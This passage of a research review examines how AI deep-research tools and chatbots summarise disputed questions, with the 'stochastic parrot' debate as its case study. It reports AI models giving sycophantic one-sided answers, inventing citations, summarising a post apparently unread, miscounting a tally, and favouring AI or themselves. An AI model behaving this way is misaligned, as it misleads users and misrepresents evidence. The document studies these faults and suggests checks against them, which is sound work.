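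The tools didn't consistently favour one position. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research about the same debate in two wordings, each implying a different side, it gave a one-sided answer that agreed with the question both times. They call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to believe.

A simpler explanation is that the tool did what the user requested. Someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for reasons, and a human librarian might also provide only those. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to include a neutral version of each question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of design for short answers, with five wordings ranging from a plain choice between two options to "don't you agree". If a model answers "yes" more often than it chose the same option under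 the neutral wording, that suggests a bias towards agreement. DeepTRACE has no such comparison, so we can't infer from its percentages how often the tools give one-sided answers to neutral questions.

DeepTRACE's definition of one-sidedness can also make answers seem more or less balanced than they are. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements counts as one-sided, because it contains nothing for or against. That may have inflated the score for Copilot, where only 13% of the statements were relevant and no answer was overconfident. A single opposing sentence is enough for an answer to count as balanced, even though GPT-5 Deep Research averaged 142 statements per answer. Human annotators checked samples of the confidence scores and the judgments about support, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.72 and 0.62, respectively. They did not check the "for" and "against" labels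 used to calculate the one-sidedness score.

Other measures are more favorable. *AgentDisCo* (2026) reports a balance score of 84 out of 100 for the Chinese tool Doubao on 100 real queries. A language model grades the balance of each report as a whole, so the score isn't comparable with DeepTRACE's. *Super Research* (2026) proposes an "objectivity score" that depends on whether a report's certainty and division of evidence match the state of the debate. This is a better standard than requiring a report to include both sides, because a report on whether vaccines cause autism should not treat the two answers as equally plausible.

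### Comparison with human reviewers

Scientists sometimes prefer what these tools write to what experts write. Asai and colleagues had 16 scientists compare OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the task and 70% when it used GPT-4o, but they preferred GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search system only 32% of the time. GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'.

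Length may explain much of the preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the human answers, and the researchers attributed OpenScholar's advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. The scientists also didn't judge whether an answer treated a dispute fairly. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers don't think such systems can fully automate research synthesis.

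Successors to OpenScholar are still in use. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that the project led to ScholarQA, which became the report generator in Asta. Tools in this line can therefore match experts in scientists' judgment, but can also replace two thirds of a report's references when someone repeats a question.

Human reviewers are selective in ways that models are not. In the papers that Liu and colleagues studied, between 7% and 10% of citations were to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, and the share was highest when the authors were citing support for a claim. For the models it was never above 1.6%. People also generalize too freely. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 54% contained a broad conclusion of the kind they were counting, so the model summaries added to a habit that the papers' authors already had.

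The human standard in these experiments is open to question too. Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every departure from the published review as an error, and one of the two experts who scored the syntheses was the lead author of that review. He preferred Claude's synthesis, while the other expert slightly preferred Codex's. DeepTRACE has no human comparison, so a one-sidedness rate of 55% could be better or worse than the rate for people answering the same leading questions.

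### How far the results apply to current tools

Most of the products in these audits still exist, but the models inside them have changed. DeepTRACE tested ChatGPT's Deep Research with GPT-5. The tool ran on GPT-5.6 Sol by the summer of 2026, when Al Kalbani and colleagues used it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested Perplexity's deep-research model that July, alongside newer competitors. Stronger models have come out since then, so DeepTRACE's exact percentages are out of date.

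A stronger model should be better at telling a passing mention from a real discussion, but it still can't read an article that a website blocks or a critical paper that the ranking has already removed. Those faults come from the system around the model, and fixing them can make a large difference. The library login nearly doubled what Codex found without any change to the model.

The claim that AI reviews take one side therefore holds for the consumer tools of August 2025 when they answered leading questions, and they usually took the side the question favoured. The claim is unproven for neutral questions, where the audits instead found missing papers, exaggerated agreement and softened criticism. Most of these faults would favour the most famous and most often repeated view, even if the person asking doesn't hold it.

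## How AI-written accounts present the parrot debate

Nobody seems to have measured what AI tools write when asked whether language models understand. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a study that came close, in which the philosopher David Freeborn gave various AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire for professional philosophers. Other researchers have asked models whether they are conscious, which on most accounts of understanding is a different question.

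The remaining evidence is seven published examples, which can show that a fault occurs but not how often. Five come from pages credited to one or more AI models, and two from pages with no stated author. None is a full review like those Asta or Deep Research produces, so they are weak evidence about how those tools would handle the dispute.

### A summary of a post that Gemini may not have read

In May 2026, the news site PulseAugur published three sentences about Bender's post on the phrase "stochastic parrot", under the heading *Stochastic Parrots article questions LLM ethics and impact*. The site labels the text as written by Google Gemini. According to the text, the post covers bias, environmental impact and the potential for misuse.

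Those are roughly the subjects of the 2021 paper. Bender's post, *Stochastic Parrots*, is about the phrase itself, which she had been following on social media because linguists rarely get to watch a new phrase develop from the start. The only source PulseAugur lists is a message on the social network Mastodon containing the post's title and a link. Gemini seems to have generated its description from the title, and the result resembles the more famous 2021 paper.

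### One question, three sessions

The company Opper runs a website called the AI Roundtable, which puts a question to several models and publishes their answers. According to Opper's *About the AI Roundtable*, each model first answers without seeing the others' responses. In a debate, if the models disagree, they then see one another's votes and reasoning and can change their answers. Another model writes a summary at the end.

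In the first session, Opper's *Should LLMs truly be called "intelligent"*, six models considered whether language models should be called intelligent because "they are able to understand and act rationally". Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.4, Sonar Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all voted no, for largely the same reasons. They wrote that language models only predict the next token, state falsehoods with confidence and fail when someone rewords a problem. Two cited Searle's Chinese Room, and none named an experiment. Sonar Pro supplied numbered citations, but the session text doesn't include the sources.

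In two other sessions, Opper asked the same six models the same question along with a second one, whether "AI" should include language models. One session was a poll, in which the models voted four to two for yes. The other was a debate, which began three to three and ended four to two for yes.

The second question makes the two sessions harder to compare, because language models count as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave this as one of its reasons for voting yes. But the extra question can't explain why Claude described the evidence differently. In the first session, it wrote that there was "no internal model of the world that grounds meaning the way human cognition does". In the debate, it wrote that recent research shows that language models "develop internal world models". The two statements are just about compatible, since a world model like Othello-GPT's board doesn't have to ground meaning,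 but someone who read only the first session would not learn that this research exists.

The models answered the longer question in both a poll and a debate, whose first round works exactly like a poll. Only Sonar Pro voted differently in that round than in the poll, which gives a rough idea of how much the votes vary by chance. Four of the six models changed sides between the short question and the poll with the longer one, so the wording probably mattered more than chance, though six votes are very few.

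Opper claims that agreement among five leading models is "a stronger signal than any single answer". That would be true if the models made their mistakes independently, but they learn from much of the same text. These six all gave the same answer, and most of them abandoned it when the question changed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's switch during the debate is informative because the tied vote gave it no majority to follow. It credited Claude's argument that functional understanding is the only kind anyone can verify, even in other people. Its earlier position was that "true" understanding requires subjective consciousness, and its new one was close to an ability-based account. It also argued that models build rich internal representations, but its switch depended mainly on the new definition of understanding.

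### A tally that doesn't match the answers

Opper also asked models to name a question they often get where the common answer, including their own, is probably wrong. Of the fifteen that answered, ten agreed that calling AI a "stochastic parrot" is probably an overconfident oversimplification, according to the summary at the top of Opper's *What's a question you get a lot*.

Only two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6, discussed the parrot label. Six others wrote about consciousness, one wrote about creativity and one objected to treating understanding as a yes-or-no question. The remaining five wrote about careers, jobs and productivity. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the six that wrote about consciousness, argued that models hedge too much and that the honest answer is "almost certainly not". The model that wrote the summary counted this as support for taking AI understanding and consciousness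 more seriously.

The same model can also describe itself in opposite ways. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) collects chatbots' answers to the question "Are you conscious?" from March and April 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered no and described itself as a mathematical model designed to predict the next word. In Opper's poll, which invited models to reject their usual answers, Gemini 3 Flash called that kind of description a "profound oversimplification" and cited models that form a map of a game board.

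### Two accounts without a stated author

Agents Squads' *The Understanding Debate* is a long article with a section for each side. The case for the parrot view cites next-token training, the lack of sensory experience, the Chinese Room and invented facts. The case against it cites correct answers to new questions, internal representations of places and dates, and the argument that direct experience may not be necessary because blind people understand "red". The article concludes that language models understand how concepts relate ("structural" understanding) and how to use them ("operational" understanding), but lack the kinds of understanding that need feeling or contact with the world.

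AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* is a short report on Bender's interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum. She explains there that the phrase applies to language models, not to all AI, and that she didn't mean it as an insult. A comment below the report takes her side, and no critic appears. That is normal for a report on an interview, but an AI review tool that relied on it would get only Bender's side.

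The table sets out the seven accounts. The first five name an AI model as the writer.

| Account | Which claims it discusses | Does it define understanding? | Evidence for the parrot view | Evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulseAugur | None of the three | No | None | None | None |
| Opper, short question | Surface statistics and no meaning, merged | Some answers do, as grounding or awareness | Next-token training, Chinese Room, false statements, brittleness | Useful abilities, mentioned in passing | No, 6–0 |
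| Opper, longer question, poll | The same two, merged | The yes voters do, by what a system can do | False statements, lack of grounding, failures on new problems | Problem solving, translation, code | Yes, 4–2 |
| Opper, longer question, debate | The same two, merged | The yes voters do, by what a system can do | Chinese Room, false statements, brittleness | Internal world models, the systems reply, human error | Yes, 4–2, after a tie |
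| Opper, summary of the open poll | All merged with consciousness | No | None | None | The label is too simple |
| Agents Squads | Surface statistics and no meaning, merged | Yes, as four kinds | Next-token training, no senses, Chinese Room, false statements | New questions, maps and dates, the analogy with blindness | In between |
| AInauten | No meaning | No | None | None | Sides with Bender |

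### Comparison with Bender and two surveys

None of the seven accounts mentions that Bender calls the phrase a description, not a hypothesis. Agents Squads has a section on what evidence would settle the debate, which assumes that the phrase makes a testable claim. Researchers have made the same assumption. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, the physics test with coloured grids, set out to "validate the argument of stochastic parrot" and reports having verified it.

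Gemini 3 Flash's version in the open poll is further from the original. In that version, people use the term to stress that there is no "soul" or "consciousness" behind the text. The 2021 paper's argument was about communicative intent, so someone who accepted Gemini's version might think that the argument depends on a theory of consciousness.

Millière and Buckner assess grammar, meaning, representation, reasoning and several other abilities separately instead of giving a single verdict on understanding, and they report how the evidence on each has changed. One of these is compositionality, the ability to work out what a new sentence means from its parts. On artificial tests, transformers scored almost perfectly when known words appeared in familiar sentence structures, but they failed almost completely when the structure was new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than in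 training. Later researchers traced some of the failures to accidental features of the test, and removing these raised the scores significantly.

In Opper's first session, Grok 4.1 Fast reduced this kind of evidence to the claim that language models "fail on novel tasks outside their training distribution". This is true of some tests and some models, but it leaves out the rest of the evidence. Several no voters also committed the redescription fallacy. In the open poll, Kimi K2.6 raised the survey's objection to this fallacy, writing that the usual answer confuses a training objective with the limits of what a system has learned. Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family, had called language models "passive reactors that predict text continuations".

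In the first session, Grok also wrote that true intelligence requires consciousness, as if this were settled. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Earlier writers mostly dismissed the idea, while some recent ones think that the conscious experience of imagining something may be essential. For example, you can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give you something more. The sceptics among these philosophers may be right about that kind of understanding, but a fair account would explain that it is one kind among several.

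Agents Squads does better on this point than any of Opper's sessions because it separates kinds of understanding before reaching a verdict, but its facts are less reliable. It states that language models process only text, although developers now train their main models on images too. It lists proofs of new theorems as possible future evidence against the parrot view, but models produced many such proofs in 2026. It reports that models encode geography without mentioning that simple word embeddings do too, and it names no study that readers could check. It opens with two quotations attributed only to "Critics" and "Defenders".

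### Why an account might lean one way

Searching for the phrase "stochastic parrot" may bias which papers an AI tool finds. The search will find the 2021 paper and work that uses its vocabulary, but it could miss the Othello-GPT experiment, which its researchers described in terms of world representations. Human researchers search this way too, and a footnote in the physics paper gives a Google Scholar search for "llms are stochastic parrot". This bias is conjecture for the parrot debate, although the DeepTRACE audit found that leading questions affect answers in general. It is also unclear which side any bias would favor, because opponents of the label often put it in their titles.

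Another possible reason is the fame of the 2021 paper. Liu and colleagues found that models favour heavily cited work. The paper may have far more citations than any reply, and this may shape what AI tools write about it. PulseAugur's summary is consistent with both conjectures, but one summary can't confirm them.

The examples merge separate claims, though nobody has tested whether this makes accounts one-sided. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes the merging to the title of the 2021 paper, since "you only get 5 words" and the title was what spread. The post calls the critique "philosophically undead" because it is refuted on some readings and valid on others. Evidence of a world model can seem to refute the whole critique if a writer overlooks the no-meaning claim, and the lack of grounding can seem to vindicate all of it if a writer overlooks the surface-statistics claim.

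Post-training also teaches models what to write about themselves. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), DeTure measured this in 115 models over 4,595 conversations. Each conversation began with a question about the model's preferences, continued with a creative task it chose and ended with a survey about its experience. DeTure argues that developers train models to deny having experiences, and that a model taught to misrepresent itself can't be trusted about anything else. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) accepts only the narrower point that a statement isn't good evidence about experience if training produced it.

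Counting models' denials of consciousness can't show that the denials are false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked more than a hundred questions of models from three families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied having it themselves. Classifiers trained to detect beliefs in the models' activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This is weak support for the denials, since similar classifiers have failed on simple negations, and training could change what a model represents as well as what it writes. As *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) points out, nobody knows how often the same systems would claim to have experiences without that training.

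Researchers have tested whether models deny consciousness, but the effect of training on their answers about understanding is conjecture. *Who Put the I in AI?* makes such an effect more plausible by reporting that safety training also makes models less inclined to attribute minds to animals and natural objects. If training can change what a model writes about animals, it could also change what it writes about other language models. In Opper's *Are LLMs conscious in their current state*, GPT-5.5 moved from consciousness to understanding in a single sentence, attributing models' behaviour to "statistical pattern learning and prediction over text, not by conscious understanding". Three of the four models in that poll chose "Probably not, but we don't know for sure", an option that a yes-or-no question wouldn't offer.

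Other research suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models asked for open-ended advice on investments, study, careers and startups usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models also favour themselves. In one of its studies the differences were often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which the paper describes as large because models use so little of the scale. An instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" left the preference unchanged in five of six repeats and slightly weaker in the sixth.

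Models don't favour AI in every setting. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw how each had performed and had to bet on one, they tended to bet on the algorithm, even when the humans had done better. The main results date from mid-2024, and smaller models were more inconsistent. None of these studies asked models to weigh evidence about understanding, so any effect on this debate is conjecture. Trained denial would push an account towards the parrot view and a preference for AI would push it away, but nobody has compared the strength of the two effects.

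### Writing or checking a fair review

The faults in these examples suggest some precautions for anyone who writes a review of this question, or reads one that a machine wrote:

1. Name the models and give the date of the evidence. Agents Squads treated all language models as text-only and described new theorems as something for the future.
2. Give the copying, surface-statistics and no-meaning claims separate verdicts, and keep consciousness apart from all three. Opper's summary of the open poll turned answers about consciousness into votes about parrots.
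3. State what understanding requires. If the review assumes that it requires consciousness, as Grok did, it should add that philosophers disagree.
4. Search for "world model", "interpretability", "symbol grounding" and "conceptual role" as well as "stochastic parrot". This guards against the conjectured effect of the phrase on the search.
5. Open the sources and compare them with their summaries, starting with the famous ones. PulseAugur's summary sounds plausible to anyone who knows the 2021 paper and hasn't read the post.
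6. Recount any tally, and trace quotations to a named speaker. "Ten of fifteen" fell to two when the count included only answers about the label.
7. Ask the tool the question in several wordings, including a neutral one, and look for evidence that appears in only some of the answers. Claude mentioned research on world models in one session and left it out of another. Telling the tool to be neutral may not be enough, since that instruction barely reduced self-preference.
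8. Check that each piece of evidence suits the claim it supports, which is one of the questions in Chen and colleagues' guide. The no voters' appeal to next-token training fails this check.
9. Don't count what a model writes about its own understanding as evidence for either side. Gemini 3 Flash gave two incompatible accounts of itself, and each suited the question it was asked.
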